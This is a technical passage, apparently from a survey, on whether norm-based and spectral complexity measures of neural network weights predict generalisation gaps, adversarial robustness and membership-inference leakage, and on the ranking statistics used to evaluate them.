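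The rule has drawbacks. Checking the loss on the whole training set after every update would take too long, so Jiang and colleagues estimated it from 100 random batches, and the final losses scattered around 0.01. Even these small differences had a rank correlation of 0.149 with the generalization gap. Most practical training recipes also use data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images, but Jiang and colleagues had to leave it out because networks trained with it often cannot reach such a low loss.

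A common loss threshold is harder to use in adversarial training because some variants, such as TRADES and MART, minimise different losses from the original method, so the same threshold would not be comparable across them. Kim and colleagues included both variants, and instead grouped the trained networks by their cross-entropy on attacked training images, in steps of 0.1. Across all networks, this loss had a correlation of −0.78 with the robust generalisation gap, but the average correlation within groups was only −0.12. Without such grouping, any measure that reflects how closely a network fits the attacked training images will seem to predict the gap.

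Before computing the measures, Jiang and colleagues also folded batch normalisation, an operation that rescales each layer's outputs, into the neighbouring weights. Otherwise, networks that compute the same function could have very different norms.

### Comparing the rankings with Kendall's τ

Take any two networks from the grid. The measure and the target order them alike if the network with the higher measure also has the higher target. Kendall's τ counts such pairs:

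τ = (pairs ordered alike − pairs ordered oppositely) / (all pairs).

Kendall's τ runs from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 1, when the rankings are identical. The 2,187 networks form about 2.4 million pairs. If the measure and the gap put 70% of these pairs in the same order and 30% in the opposite order, τ is 0.4. A tied pair adds nothing to the numerator but still counts in the denominator.

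τ ignores the size of the differences, which suits measures whose values are far too large to serve as estimates of the error. It is also the same for a measure, its square root and its logarithm.

Jiang and colleagues added random noise to each network's true gap and scored the result as if it were a complexity measure. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points gave τ = 0.714, and a standard deviation of 5 points gave τ = 0.438. So a measure with τ = 0.4 ranks these networks about as well as an estimate of the gap that is typically off by 5 points.

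### Varying one setting at a time

A measure can reach a respectable τ while being no more useful than counting layers. Jiang and colleagues imagine a measure that ranks networks perfectly by depth but at random when their depths are equal. In their grid, it would score τ = 0.362. Two thirds of all pairs differ in depth, and this score means that depth alone orders about 77% of those pairs correctly. Among the pairs with equal depth, correct and incorrect orderings cancel out on average.

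To expose this, they compute τ among networks that differ in only one setting. For dropout, they hold the other six settings fixed, which leaves a group of three networks, and compute τ within that group. They repeat this for all 3⁶ = 729 combinations of the other settings and average the results. In general,

ψᵢ = average of τ(networks that differ only in setting i), over all values of the other settings,

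Ψ = (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψ₇) / 7.

The depth-only measure has a high ψ for depth but a ψ of about zero for the other six settings, so its Ψ is only 0.11.

Ψ gives every setting equal weight, even one that hardly changes the gap, so that noise easily reverses the small differences. The estimate that is off by 2 points has a ψ of 0.717 for depth but only 0.360 for width, and its Ψ is 0.487. Some measures also score lower because some settings cannot change them. The parameter count does not change with batch size, dropout, learning rate, optimiser or weight decay, so five of its seven ψ values are exactly zero.

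Averaging can also hide disagreement between groups. A ψ of zero may mean that a measure carries no information, or that it ranks the models perfectly in half of the groups and backwards in the other half. Kim and colleagues therefore report the standard deviation of τ across groups. For the product of spectral norms, ψ is 0.13 and the standard deviation is 0.47 when batch size is varied and the target is the robust generalisation gap.

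Part of that spread is unavoidable with such small groups. When a setting has only two values, each group contains two networks, so τ can only be +1 or −1 unless the networks tie. When the number of attack steps varies, the same measure has a ψ of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.99, which is the standard deviation of any mix of +1s and −1s that averages 0.11. A large standard deviation in this column therefore adds little information about the measure beyond ψ.

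### Testing for a common cause

Suppose that stronger weight decay lowers both a norm and the generalisation gap. The lower norm might be what reduces the gap, or weight decay might affect the two separately. ψ would be positive in both cases. Jiang and colleagues tried to separate them with a conditional-independence test:

1. For each pair of networks, record whether the first has the higher measure and whether it has the larger gap.
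2. Sort the networks into groups that share the values of certain settings, and compare only networks in the same group.
3. Compute the mutual information, which is the amount by which the answer about the measure reduces uncertainty about the gap. Average it over the groups and divide by the uncertainty that existed without the measure, so that the score lies between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat this for every choice of no, one or two shared settings, and keep the lowest score.

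In symbols, V_μ and V_g are the two answers and S is the set of shared settings:

K = min over S with |S| ≤ 2 of I(V_μ; V_g | S) / H(V_g | S),

where I is the mutual information and H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

The depth-only measure scores zero because it has the same value for all networks of equal depth. The parameter count also scores zero because depth and width together determine it. Other scores tend to be low too. For example, if a measure and the gap rank 70% of pairs in the same order, τ is 0.4, but the normalised information within that set of pairs is only 0.12.

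The score is also 0.12 if they order 30% of the pairs alike. The test ignores direction, so a measure that consistently ranks networks backwards can get a high score. The score is therefore a poor guide to whether a low norm is good or bad.

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a public contest that ranked entries by this score alone, because the organisers considered it more principled than Ψ. Contestants submitted code that computed a measure, and the organisers ran it on networks the contestants had not seen. The contest rules illustrate the grouping with two learning rates and two depths, which give four groups.

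Dziugaite and colleagues object that a positive score does not establish a cause. If three or more settings jointly influence both the measure and the gap, the others can still create a correlation when two are held fixed. Holding all of them fixed makes the score zero, even for a measure that does affect generalisation. The test can still cast doubt on a causal explanation.

### When the groups and the pool disagree

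Consider six imaginary networks, with two depths and three levels of dropout:

| Depth | Dropout | Measure | Generalisation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| shallow | none | 1 | 30 |
| shallow | some | 2 | 28 |
| shallow | heavy | 3 | 26 |
| deep | none | 11 | 50 |
| deep | some | 12 | 48 |
| deep | heavy | 13 | 46 |

Among the shallow networks, a higher measure always goes with a smaller gap, so τ = −1. The same is true among the deep ones. But the six networks form 15 pairs, and nine of these match a shallow network with a deep one. In all nine, the deep network has both the higher measure and the larger gap. The pooled correlation is therefore

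τ = (9 − 6) / 15 = +0.2.

This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Here depth raises both the measure and the gap, while dropout raises the measure but lowers the gap. The pooled τ depends on how many depths the researcher includes. Adding a third, greater depth at the same spacing would add more pairs of models with different depths and raise the pooled τ to (27 − 9)/36 = +0.5, although τ within each depth would still be −1.

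Martin and Mahoney found such a reversal in the contest's own networks. Among 54 networks trained on SVHN, larger spectral norms went with higher test accuracy at each depth, but with lower accuracy when the depths were pooled. They did not use the contest's score in their analysis because a single aggregate would have hidden this. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022) describes a possible case among 200 translation networks, where the reversal appeared when the set included networks trained with unusually large learning rates. A few extreme settings may therefore be enough to change the overall trend.

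The pooled and within-group correlations both describe the data correctly. The pooled correlation may be useful for choosing among networks of many depths, but it would mislead someone who has settled on an architecture and is tuning dropout. That person needs the correlation among networks of that depth.

### Fixing one setting

Kim and colleagues introduced π, which holds one setting fixed and lets all the others vary:

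πₖ = average of τ(all networks that share a value of setting k), over the values of k.

In Jiang and colleagues' grid, ψ for depth would average 729 values of τ, each computed from three networks, while π for depth would average three values of τ, each computed from 729 networks.

π can show that a measure works only within one kind of network. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the logarithm of the product of Frobenius norms ranged from roughly 50 to 100 for ResNet18, a common image classifier, and from 140 to 200 for the larger WRN28-10. A pooled ranking therefore largely separates the architectures, and fixing the architecture raised this measure's correlation with the robust generalisation gap from 0.18 to 0.37.

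ψ handles the six-network example of Simpson's paradox well, although they present the paradox as a weakness of ψ. When dropout is varied, ψ is −1, which is the correct trend at each depth. ψ is less useful when the trend changes direction between groups, because positive and negative values then cancel.

π has a similar problem. All the other settings still vary within each of its groups, so any of them can produce a Simpson's paradox there. It is also an average over the values of the fixed setting, and a measure that works under one training method but fails under three others may end up with an unremarkable π. Kim and colleagues deal with this by also plotting τ separately for each training method.

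The reported standard deviations are usually much smaller for π than for ψ. This is not strong evidence that π is more reliable, because each τ used to compute π comes from hundreds of networks, compared with two, three or four for ψ.

### Counting wrong predictions

Dziugaite and colleagues object to averages more generally. They regard a measure as a small theory of generalisation and argue that a theory should work under all the conditions it is meant to cover, so they look for conditions under which a measure fails.

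They define an "environment" as a pair of training configurations that differ in one setting, such as a depth of 2 or 3 blocks of layers with the learning rate, width, dataset and training set size fixed. They trained ten networks from different random seeds for each configuration, which gives 100 pairs of networks per environment. The sign-error is the share of these pairs in which the measure wrongly predicts which network has the larger gap. It equals (1 − τ)/2 when τ is computed over the same pairs, so 0 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is always wrong. The robust sign-error is the highest sign-error across all environments.

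Some wrong predictions are only noise. Researchers estimate each gap from a finite test set, and if two estimates are close, nobody knows which network really has the larger gap. Let Δ be the difference between the estimated gaps and n the number of test images. Dziugaite and colleagues give the pair a weight proportional to

max{0, (1 − 2·exp(−nΔ²/2))² − 0.5}.

With 10,000 test images, a pair gets no weight if its gaps differ by less than about 2 percentage points, and about nine tenths of the maximum weight if they differ by 3. They also drop an environment if its weighted pairs amount to fewer than 12 effective samples. Width hardly changed the gap in their networks, so this rule left only 328 of the 4,000 environments that compare widths.

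The filter makes the sign-errors more reliable, but the results no longer cover changes that move the gap by less than 2 points. Many practical choices between good networks may involve differences this small.

All 24 measures failed completely under the worst-case standard, since each had a sign-error of 1 in at least one environment. But the maximum sign-error can be the same for a measure that fails in one environment and a measure that fails in all of them, and testing more environments can raise it but never lower it. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore also report the mean, the 90th percentile and the full distribution. On SVHN alone, every measure had a maximum of 1, but many had a 90th percentile close to zero.

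The distribution of sign-errors can also help show where a measure fails. For one measure based on how much noise the weights tolerate, ten SVHN environments that varied depth had a sign-error above 0.01. All ten involved wide networks trained with small learning rates on only 6,250 images.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that a small change in learning rate or a switch to a related optimiser can reverse the path norm's trend as the training set grows, while barely affecting the network's performance. They argue that anyone who proposes a new measure should check for this kind of fragility.

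### Does the measure pick a good network?

Someone with 50 trained networks may only want to choose one. Nakai and colleagues therefore add normalised regret. They take the network that the measure ranks best, usually the one with the lowest value, and compute

normalised regret = (gap of chosen network − smallest gap) / (largest gap − smallest gap).

It is 0 for the best available choice and 1 for the worst. The gap in their study is the corruption gap.

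A measure can do well on regret and badly on τ. Suppose five networks have gaps of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 points. One measure gives the 10-point network the lowest value but ranks the other four in reverse order. Its τ is (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2, and its regret is 0. A second measure ranks the first four networks correctly but gives the 50-point network the lowest value. Its τ is +0.2, and its regret is 1.

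Regret depends on a single choice from each set of networks, so chance affects it heavily unless there are many sets. Nakai and colleagues had 26 sets, some of which shared trained networks. Choosing at random gave an average regret of 0.394, which is a better benchmark than 0.5. Normalised regret also depends on the worst network in the set. If the best network has a gap of 10 points, the chosen one 12 and the worst 30, the normalised regret is 0.1. Adding one failed network with a gap of 90 points lowers it to 0.025, although the choice is no better.

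The results can also depend on which networks are excluded. Nakai and colleagues trained every network for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) but limited their main selection analysis to networks with a cross-entropy of at most 0.01. They had not fixed this threshold in advance, and some comparisons between families of measures changed when they removed it.

The scores differ widely on the six imaginary networks from the Simpson's paradox example. The sign-errors in the table omit the noise weights, and the conditional-independence test holds at most one setting fixed because there are only two settings.

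| Score | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled τ | +0.2 | all 15 pairs |
| ψ for dropout | −1 | changes in dropout at a fixed depth |
| ψ for depth | +1 | changes in depth at a fixed level of dropout |
| Ψ | 0 | the average of the two ψ values |
| Conditional-independence score | 0.03 | information about the gap, regardless of direction |
| π with depth fixed | −1 | all networks of the same depth |
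| π with dropout fixed | +1 | all networks with the same dropout |
| Mean sign-error | 0.67 | the nine pairs that differ in one setting |
| Robust sign-error | 1 | the worst of those nine pairs |
| Normalised regret | 0.17 | the network with the lowest measure |

Choosing the network with the lowest measure from all six gives a gap of 30 points, where the smallest gap is 26 and the largest is 50. Choosing the same way among only the deep networks gives the one with the largest gap of that group.

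## Do weight measures predict performance on new clean data?

The generalisation bounds concern performance on clean images, so the measures derived from them should predict that best. In the first large test, Jiang and colleagues evaluated about 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN. A few weight-based measures predicted the generalisation gap moderately well, but the one taken most directly from the spectral bounds ranked the networks mostly in the reverse of their actual order.

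### The scores on CIFAR-10

The networks had 2, 4 or 8 blocks of three convolutional layers each, with 192, 384 or 768 filters per layer. The table gives each measure's correlation with the generalisation gap across the 2,187 combinations of settings on CIFAR-10. A measure that works as intended has positive values throughout. ψ is the average rank correlation when only one setting varies, and Ψ is the average of the seven ψ values. The last column averages ψ over the six settings other than depth.

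| Measure | τ | Ψ | ψ for depth | Average ψ for the other six settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.03 |
| Sum of squared Frobenius norms | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | −0.30 | 0.12 | −0.91 | 0.29 |
| Rebalanced sum of squared Frobenius norms | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.56 | −0.48 | −0.91 | −0.41 |
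| Product of spectral norms over margin | −0.57 | −0.46 | −0.91 | −0.38 |
| Spectral complexity | −0.58 | −0.51 | −0.91 | −0.44 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.53 | −0.49 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| Summed Frobenius-to-spectral ratio | −0.01 | 0.24 | −0.90 | 0.43 |

Spectral complexity here is a convolutional version of the PAC-Bayes bound that uses each layer's distance from its initial weights instead of its Frobenius norm. In these networks, higher spectral complexity was associated with a smaller gap, whichever of the seven settings varied, although the bound predicts the opposite. The result on SVHN was similar, with τ = −0.63 and Ψ = −0.46.

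This result is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard deviation of Ψ for spectral complexity was below 0.01 over five repetitions on CIFAR-10. The stopping rule doesn't explain it either, since stopping at a training loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01 still gave τ = −0.43.

Path norm did much better, with a τ of 0.37 on CIFAR-10 and 0.56 on SVHN, and Jiang and colleagues report a positive ψ for every setting. (One of their tables has −0.19 for dropout on CIFAR-10, but the average over the five repetitions is +0.26.) An estimate of the gap that is typically off by 5 percentage points scored a τ of 0.44, a little better than path norm's 0.37. So path norm is informative about these networks, but it would often be wrong about which of two has the larger gap.

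The best predictor in the study measures how large a change to its weights, relative to each weight's size, a network can tolerate in the worst case before its training error reaches 10%. Networks that tolerated larger changes had smaller gaps, and the inverse of this tolerance reached τ = 0.48 and Ψ = 0.52. The measure is not purely weight-based. It requires the training images and a search for the most damaging change to the weights, so it takes far more computation than a norm.

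### Why the spectral norms rank networks backwards

Depth explains much of this result. The deeper networks in this grid had smaller gaps, and their products of spectral norms were larger, partly because a deeper network has more layers to multiply. When only depth varied, the product had the same ψ as the parameter count, −0.91, so it reflected little more than the number of layers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the largest singular values may not be enough to capture a network's capacity.

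The two Frobenius measures show how much the results depend on the treatment of depth. The rebalanced sum is d(∏‖W_i‖_F²)^{1/d}, where d is the number of layers. It ranks networks of equal depth exactly as the plain product does, so six of the seven ψ values are identical. But taking the d-th root changes the comparison between depths so much that ψ for depth moves from −0.91 to +0.91. The pooled τ rises from −0.30 to 0.42, the highest in the table, although the rebalanced sum uses no more information about the weights than the product does.

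The same step raises Ψ less for the spectral norms. Their ψ for depth also changes from −0.91 to +0.91, but the other six ψ values stay negative and Ψ rises from −0.48 to −0.22, so depth can't be the whole explanation.

More dropout usually shrinks the generalisation gap, but it also went with larger norms. When only dropout varied, ψ was −0.72 for the product of spectral norms, −0.83 for distance from initialisation and −0.52 for the sum of squared Frobenius norms. Jiang and colleagues infer that dropout may itself be partly responsible for the growth in the norms. A likely mechanism is that dropout makes the training images harder to fit, so a network needs more updates to reach the same loss and its weights move further. Consistent with this, the number of updates needed to reach a loss of 0.1 had a ψ of −0.86 for dropout, meaning that slower runs tended to end with smaller gaps.

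They also tested two other explanations:

- **The reference point.** Spectral complexity measures how far the weights have moved from their initial values. Replacing the initial values with zero raised Ψ from −0.51 to −0.43 on CIFAR-10, which is an improvement but still the wrong sign.
- **Weight decay.** This pulls weights towards zero and could therefore distort distances from the starting point. Distance from initialisation still correlated negatively with the gap among the networks trained without weight decay.

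Distance from initialisation also shows how fragile a pooled correlation can be. Its τ was −0.26 on CIFAR-10 but +0.18 on SVHN, although each of its seven ψ values had the same sign on both datasets. On both, the measure predicted the effect of depth correctly and the effects of the other six settings backwards. The sign of τ changed because depth mattered more on SVHN, enough to outweigh the other settings. Ranking the networks by depth alone gave a pooled correlation of about 0.36 in absolute value on CIFAR-10 and 0.62 on SVHN.

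Spectral complexity with zero as the reference point reliably ranks networks in the wrong order, but it still contains information. It scored 0.036 on the conditional-independence test, which ignores direction, compared with 0.024 for path norm and 0.004 for the sum of squared Frobenius norms. Reversing its ranking would give a useful predictor for this grid, but no theory supports the reversed rule, and much of its predictive power comes from depth. Its normalised information about the gap falls from 0.22 to 0.08 once depth is known.

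### The ratio works at a fixed depth

The summed Frobenius-to-spectral ratio looks useless if one reads only its pooled τ of −0.01. Yet when the six settings other than depth vary one at a time, its average ψ is 0.43, the highest in the table. The individual values on CIFAR-10 are:

| Setting varied | ψ between the ratio and the generalisation gap |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.74 |
| Weight decay | 0.67 |
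| Batch size | 0.56 |
| Dropout | 0.35 |
| Optimiser | 0.33 |
| Width | −0.05 |
| Depth | −0.90 |

Higher learning rates generally gave smaller gaps. They also went with larger spectral norms and smaller Frobenius norms, which means that more of the weight was concentrated in the strongest directions. The ratio fell along with the gap, as expected from the compression argument. The spectral norms look like poor predictors in the first table because they rise as the gap shrinks. In the ratio they are in the denominator, so their rise helps the ratio fall with the gap.

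The sum fails when depth varies because every layer adds at least 1 to it, and usually much more, so deeper networks tend to have higher totals whatever the shape of their matrices. Dividing by the number of layers might remove much of this effect, but Jiang and colleagues did not report an averaged version. The ratio could help someone tune the learning rate of a fixed architecture, but anyone using the sum to choose between 2 blocks and 8 would almost always choose the wrong network from this grid.

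### Where path norm holds up

A measure with a high average can still fail in some comparisons. All 24 measures that Dziugaite and colleagues tested, including path norm, failed completely in at least one comparison between two configurations. But the averages agree with the earlier study in several respects. For example, path norm did well and the spectral measures did poorly in both.

That agreement is informative because the networks were different. Dziugaite and colleagues used no dropout or weight decay, and they trained every network with stochastic gradient descent with momentum. The spectral measures still did poorly, so the effect of dropout on the norms cannot be the only problem with these measures.

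Path norm did better than most measures in four places:

- **Width on CIFAR-10.** Most measures predicted the effect of width badly even on average. Path norm, with or without division by the margin, was among the few that did better.
- **Depth on SVHN.** Path norm predicted the direction of the change correctly in every comparison that survived the noise filter. No measure managed this once the CIFAR-10 networks were included.
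- **Averaged comparisons.** Dziugaite and colleagues also grouped all pairs with the same change, such as 2 blocks to 3, whatever the other settings were. Path norm divided by the margin then had a maximum sign-error well below 1, so its complete failures were confined to particular combinations of settings.
- **Predicting the size of the gap.** They fitted a straight line from each measure to the gap, choosing the line with the smallest error in the worst of 1,000 configurations. Many measures beat a constant guess, and those based on path norm were among the best.

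The results also depended on which setting changed. Norm-based measures did better than the others when the learning rate varied. Most measures also predicted the effect of training set size well. This should be the easiest case, because Dziugaite and colleagues divided each measure by the number of training images m before taking the square root, so more data lowers the measure unless the norms grow faster than m. For some measures based on Frobenius norms, the norms did grow faster than m, mostly in shallow networks with few filters, so these measures rose while the gap shrank.

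Dziugaite and colleagues use a support vector machine to show why a norm can predict the gap under some changes and fail under others. This linear classifier uses the shortest weight vector that gives every training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The closer the two classes are, the longer this vector has to be, so its length indicates how well separated they are and can be used to prove a bound on the error. But multiplying the finished vector by 10 changes its length without changing any predictions. The length is informative only because of how the training rule chose the vector, and changing the rule can make it uninformative.

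The same caution applies to neural networks. A norm can be a useful by-product of one training recipe without causing good generalisation. For example, Zhang and Louis found that small changes to the recipe can reverse the path norm's trend.

### Scale and shape in the contest networks

Martin and Mahoney studied networks from the public generalisation contest and used test accuracy as the target. A complexity measure that works should therefore correlate negatively with the target, so the signs are reversed from those above. The collection contains 96 networks similar to VGG trained on CIFAR-10 and 54 with stacked dense layers trained on SVHN. The organisers had grouped the networks by depth. Within each group, only settings such as batch size, dropout and weight decay varied, and in some groups width did too.

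The table gives Kendall's τ averaged over these groups, with the lowest and highest group values in brackets. The two norm measures are log norms averaged over layers. Martin and Mahoney use averages because sums would depend trivially on depth. α is the power-law exponent, which is low when a few eigenvalues dominate a layer. AlphaHat combines α with the largest eigenvalue.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 networks, correlation with test accuracy | SVHN networks, correlation with test accuracy |
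|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | 0.61 (0.41 to 0.73) | 0.36 (0.01 to 0.60) |
| Frobenius norm | 0.07 (−0.30 to 0.58) | −0.57 (−0.87 to −0.05) |
| α | −0.41 (−0.55 to −0.10) | −0.63 (−0.87 to −0.25) |
| AlphaHat | 0.11 (−0.06 to 0.70) | −0.53 (−0.87 to −0.14) |

At equal depth, larger spectral norms were associated with higher accuracy in all ten groups, although the correlation was practically zero in one SVHN group. Jiang and colleagues found the same backwards result in a different collection and with a different target. α had the sign that Martin and Mahoney's theory predicts in all ten groups. Its most extreme value, −0.87, comes from a group of only six networks, so it is weak evidence on its own.

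Pooling the SVHN networks reversed the trend for α, as it did for the spectral norm in the earlier example of Simpson's paradox. In the pooled data, a lower α went with lower accuracy, contrary to Martin and Mahoney's theory. The spectral norm predicted the accuracy differences between depths correctly and those between training settings incorrectly, while α did the opposite. Among the CIFAR-10 networks, the pooled trends for both measures matched those within the groups.

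Martin and Mahoney suggest a reason why norms and α play different roles. Training methods often limit norms, directly or indirectly, especially when researchers make a large change, such as to depth. Nobody trains networks to have a low α, so it may more clearly reflect the correlations that training has built into the weights. They present this as a hypothesis and did not test it.

AlphaHat was meant to combine the strengths of both, and it removed the reversal among the SVHN networks. Among the CIFAR-10 networks it was nearly useless. Its correlation with accuracy averaged 0.11 and was within 0.06 of zero in four of the six groups. One group had a strong correlation, 0.70, but it had the wrong sign.

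Problems with the networks may have contributed to these mixed results. In most of the CIFAR-10 groups, test accuracy fell as training accuracy approached 100%, which Martin and Mahoney take as a sign of overtraining. A power law also fit the eigenvalues of many layers poorly, which makes α less reliable for those layers.

Martin and Mahoney did not test the Frobenius-to-spectral ratio, but these results give indirect evidence about it. Among SVHN networks of equal depth, the more accurate ones tended to have larger spectral norms and smaller Frobenius norms, which implies a lower ratio. This agrees with the fixed-depth results from Jiang and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 networks give weaker support because their Frobenius norms showed no consistent trend.

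### When the gap and the test error disagree

The networks discussed so far classify small, ordinary photographs. *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (Vakanski and Xian, 2021) computed 25 measures for networks that classify breast tumours in ultrasound images as benign or malignant. The study varied only depth, from 2 to 8 blocks, and trained 20 networks at each depth.

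In their first experiment, Vakanski and Xian trained networks on 80% of a set of 3,574 images until the training error was 1%. In the second, they used a smaller set of 562 images, added dropout and batch normalisation, and ended training when the error on a separate validation set stopped improving. The second procedure is closer to common practice, but its networks still made many training errors, so they correlated the weight measures with the test error as well as with the gap between training and test error.

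| Measure | Trained to 1% error: τ with gap | Stopped early: τ with gap | Stopped early: τ with test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | −0.28 | 0.33 | −0.49 |
| Product of spectral norms | 0.41 | 0.28 | −0.52 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | −0.20 | 0.32 | −0.47 |
| Path norm | 0.23 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Summed Frobenius-to-spectral ratio | −0.29 | 0.28 | −0.59 |

Unlike in Jiang and colleagues' results, the product of spectral norms in the first column has the sign that the bounds predict, even though deeper networks again generalised better. Vakanski and Xian don't explain the difference. Their networks in this experiment had no batch normalisation, dropout or weight decay, and the learning rate was very low, so the spectral norms may have changed differently with depth.

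With early stopping, all five correlations change sign between the gap and test error, although path norm's correlation with the gap is practically zero. The shallowest networks were too weak to fit even the training images. Networks with 2 blocks reached 65.1% accuracy in training and 61.9% in testing, a gap of 3.2 points. Networks with 8 blocks reached 89.4% and 74.8%, a gap of 14.7 points. A high ratio went with both a larger gap and a lower test error because all three tended to come with depth. Someone who used the ratio to find the network with the smallest gap would have chosen one of the least accurate classifiers.

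In a third experiment, the networks also learned to outline the tumour. The ratio again correlated positively with the gap (0.32) and negatively with the test error (−0.35). Path norm had the opposite correlations (−0.36 with the gap and 0.34 with the test error), so it helped in choosing an accurate network but was misleading about the gap.

This study is a weak test of the measures because only depth varied. A measure could score well by tracking the number of layers, and no comparison shows what it adds at a fixed depth. The study is better evidence about the choice of prediction target, generalization gap or test error, because early stopping removes the close match between the two that held for Jiang and colleagues' fully trained networks.

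### Does a high ratio indicate memorisation?

According to the compression argument, a network with a low ratio has less room to store details of its training set. A membership inference attack is one way to look for such details without measuring test accuracy. It uses a network's outputs to try to infer whether a particular example was in the training set, and it succeeds when the outputs for training examples differ from those for new ones.

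Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, compared the ratio with the success of such attacks. They trained fully connected networks of eleven shapes on CIFAR-10 and on Volkert, a table of 58,310 examples with 180 numerical features and ten classes. They also varied the learning rate and weight decay, and used no dropout or normalisation layers. Their attack involves training 64 additional "shadow" networks to learn how the outputs for an example change when it is in the training set. This takes a lot of computation, so a measure computed from the weights alone would be useful.

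On both datasets, a higher ratio was strongly associated with more successful attacks overall, more strongly than the generalisation gap was. Preen and Smith interpret a high ratio as a sign that the layer is still close to a random matrix, which leaves the network with spare capacity to memorise individual examples. This agrees with the compression argument and with the positive fixed-depth correlations in Jiang and colleagues' grid.

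Networks with a low ratio are not necessarily more accurate. Preen and Smith cite earlier work in which networks that generalised well still leaked a great deal about their training data, and they found that the gap and the spectral measures together predicted leakage better than either did alone. For the most serious kind of leak, where the attacker was limited to one false alarm per thousand non-members, the measure consistently associated with leakage was instead a norm that combines α with the scale of the eigenvalues, and the correlation was negative.

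## Do they predict robustness to adversarial attack?

Among networks of the same architecture, some weight-based measures predict the robust generalisation gap moderately well. They are much worse at predicting robust accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from Kim and colleagues' 1,344 networks.

### The networks and the attack

Kim and colleagues trained ResNet18, WRN28-10 and WRN34-10 networks on CIFAR-10. They used standard training for 192 of the networks and adversarial training for the rest, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The adversarial training used either the original method or one of two variants, TRADES and MART. TRADES adds a penalty for differences between a network's outputs on an image and on its attacked version, while MART gives extra weight to images that the network misclassifies.

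The remaining settings were the number of attack steps in training (1 or 10), batch size, cropping and flipping, extra training images, early stopping and the optimiser. Before each update, one of the two optimisers, adversarial weight perturbation, shifts the weights in a direction that increases the loss, so that training favours weights that are less sensitive to such shifts.

They then attacked every network with 10-step PGD at the same budget, on both training and test images. The robust generalisation gaps ranged from 0 to about 70 percentage points. Some networks withstood the attack on every training image, but none of these withstood it on more than 65% of the test images.

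### Predicting the gap

The table gives each measure's correlation with the robust generalisation gap, so a measure that works as intended has positive values. The last two columns give π, the average τ among networks that share a property. The last column groups networks by their cross-entropy loss on attacked training images, in steps of 0.1.

| Measure | All networks | Same architecture | Similar training loss under attack |
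|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | −0.03 | – | −0.23 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Log product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Log product of spectral norms | −0.13 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Distance from initialisation | 0.18 | 0.32 | −0.11 |

Path norm did best overall and put about two thirds of all pairs in the right order. The product of Frobenius norms did about as well once the architecture was fixed.

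The product of spectral norms was nearly useless in every column, even though theory ties it to adversarial attacks more directly than the other measures, through the safe radius. It still did better than in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, where it tended to rank networks backwards. Its ψ averaged 0.12 here when a single setting other than architecture varied, compared with −0.41 for the settings other than depth in the earlier grid.

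Distance from initialisation correlates fairly well with robustness overall, but the correlation is slightly negative among networks with a similar training loss under attack. The measure may mostly reflect how closely a network fits the attacked training images, since a closer fit usually requires moving the weights further. However, the groups of networks with similar loss mix architectures, which especially hurts this measure and the Frobenius product.

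A further analysis by Kim and colleagues partly deals with this problem by keeping only the networks with a loss of at most 1.5 on attacked training images, which removes those that never learned to resist the attack. In this subset, path norm's correlation with the gap rose to 0.63 (their main text gives 0.68), and it stayed between 0.52 and 0.68 whichever setting they held fixed. With the architecture fixed, the correlation reached 0.47 for the Frobenius product and only 0.21 for distance from initialisation.

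Early stopping accounts for part of path norm's success in this subset. When only that setting varied, ψ was 0.88, so in about 94% of pairs the network with the higher path norm also had the larger gap. But τ was 0.52 among networks with the same early-stopping setting, so path norm must also reflect other differences.

### Why the architecture matters

The logarithm of a product of norms is a sum with one term per layer, so deeper networks tend to have higher values regardless of how they were trained. The ranges given earlier for ResNet18 and WRN28-10 don't overlap, so the log Frobenius product predicts a larger gap for WRN28-10 even if the ResNet18 network overfitted badly and the WRN28-10 network's training was stopped early.

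There are 448 networks of each architecture, so two thirds of all pairs compare different architectures. If τ is 0.37 within architectures and 0.18 overall, it must be about 0.09 for these pairs.

Like Jiang and colleagues, Kim and colleagues folded batch normalisation into the preceding layer's weights before computing the norms. In some architectures the normalisation comes first and has no preceding layer, so they inserted an artificial identity layer to absorb it. Each inserted layer adds a term to the log product, and the number of inserted layers depends on the architecture. Kim and colleagues note that no exact solution exists for all the structures in use.

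None of this matters to someone tuning a single architecture. When only one setting other than architecture varied, the Frobenius product had a higher ψ than path norm in all seven cases, averaging 0.46 against 0.34. In the subset with a loss of at most 1.5, path norm was slightly ahead, 0.63 to 0.59. Both did better than in Jiang and colleagues' grid, where the corresponding averages for the ordinary generalisation gap were 0.29 and 0.21.

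The correlations behind these averages vary a lot. For the Frobenius product, the standard deviation of τ across groups ranged from 0.39 to 0.79 for the same seven settings. Kim and colleagues trained only one network per combination, so some of the variation may come from the random seed rather than the settings.

### Predicting robust accuracy

In an appendix, Kim and colleagues repeat the analysis with robust test accuracy as the target. A complexity measure that works as intended should now correlate negatively with the target.

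| Measure | Correlation with robust accuracy, all networks | Same architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.02 | – |
| Path norm | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Log product of Frobenius norms | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Log product of spectral norms | −0.15 | −0.06 |
| Distance from initialisation | 0.10 | 0.08 |

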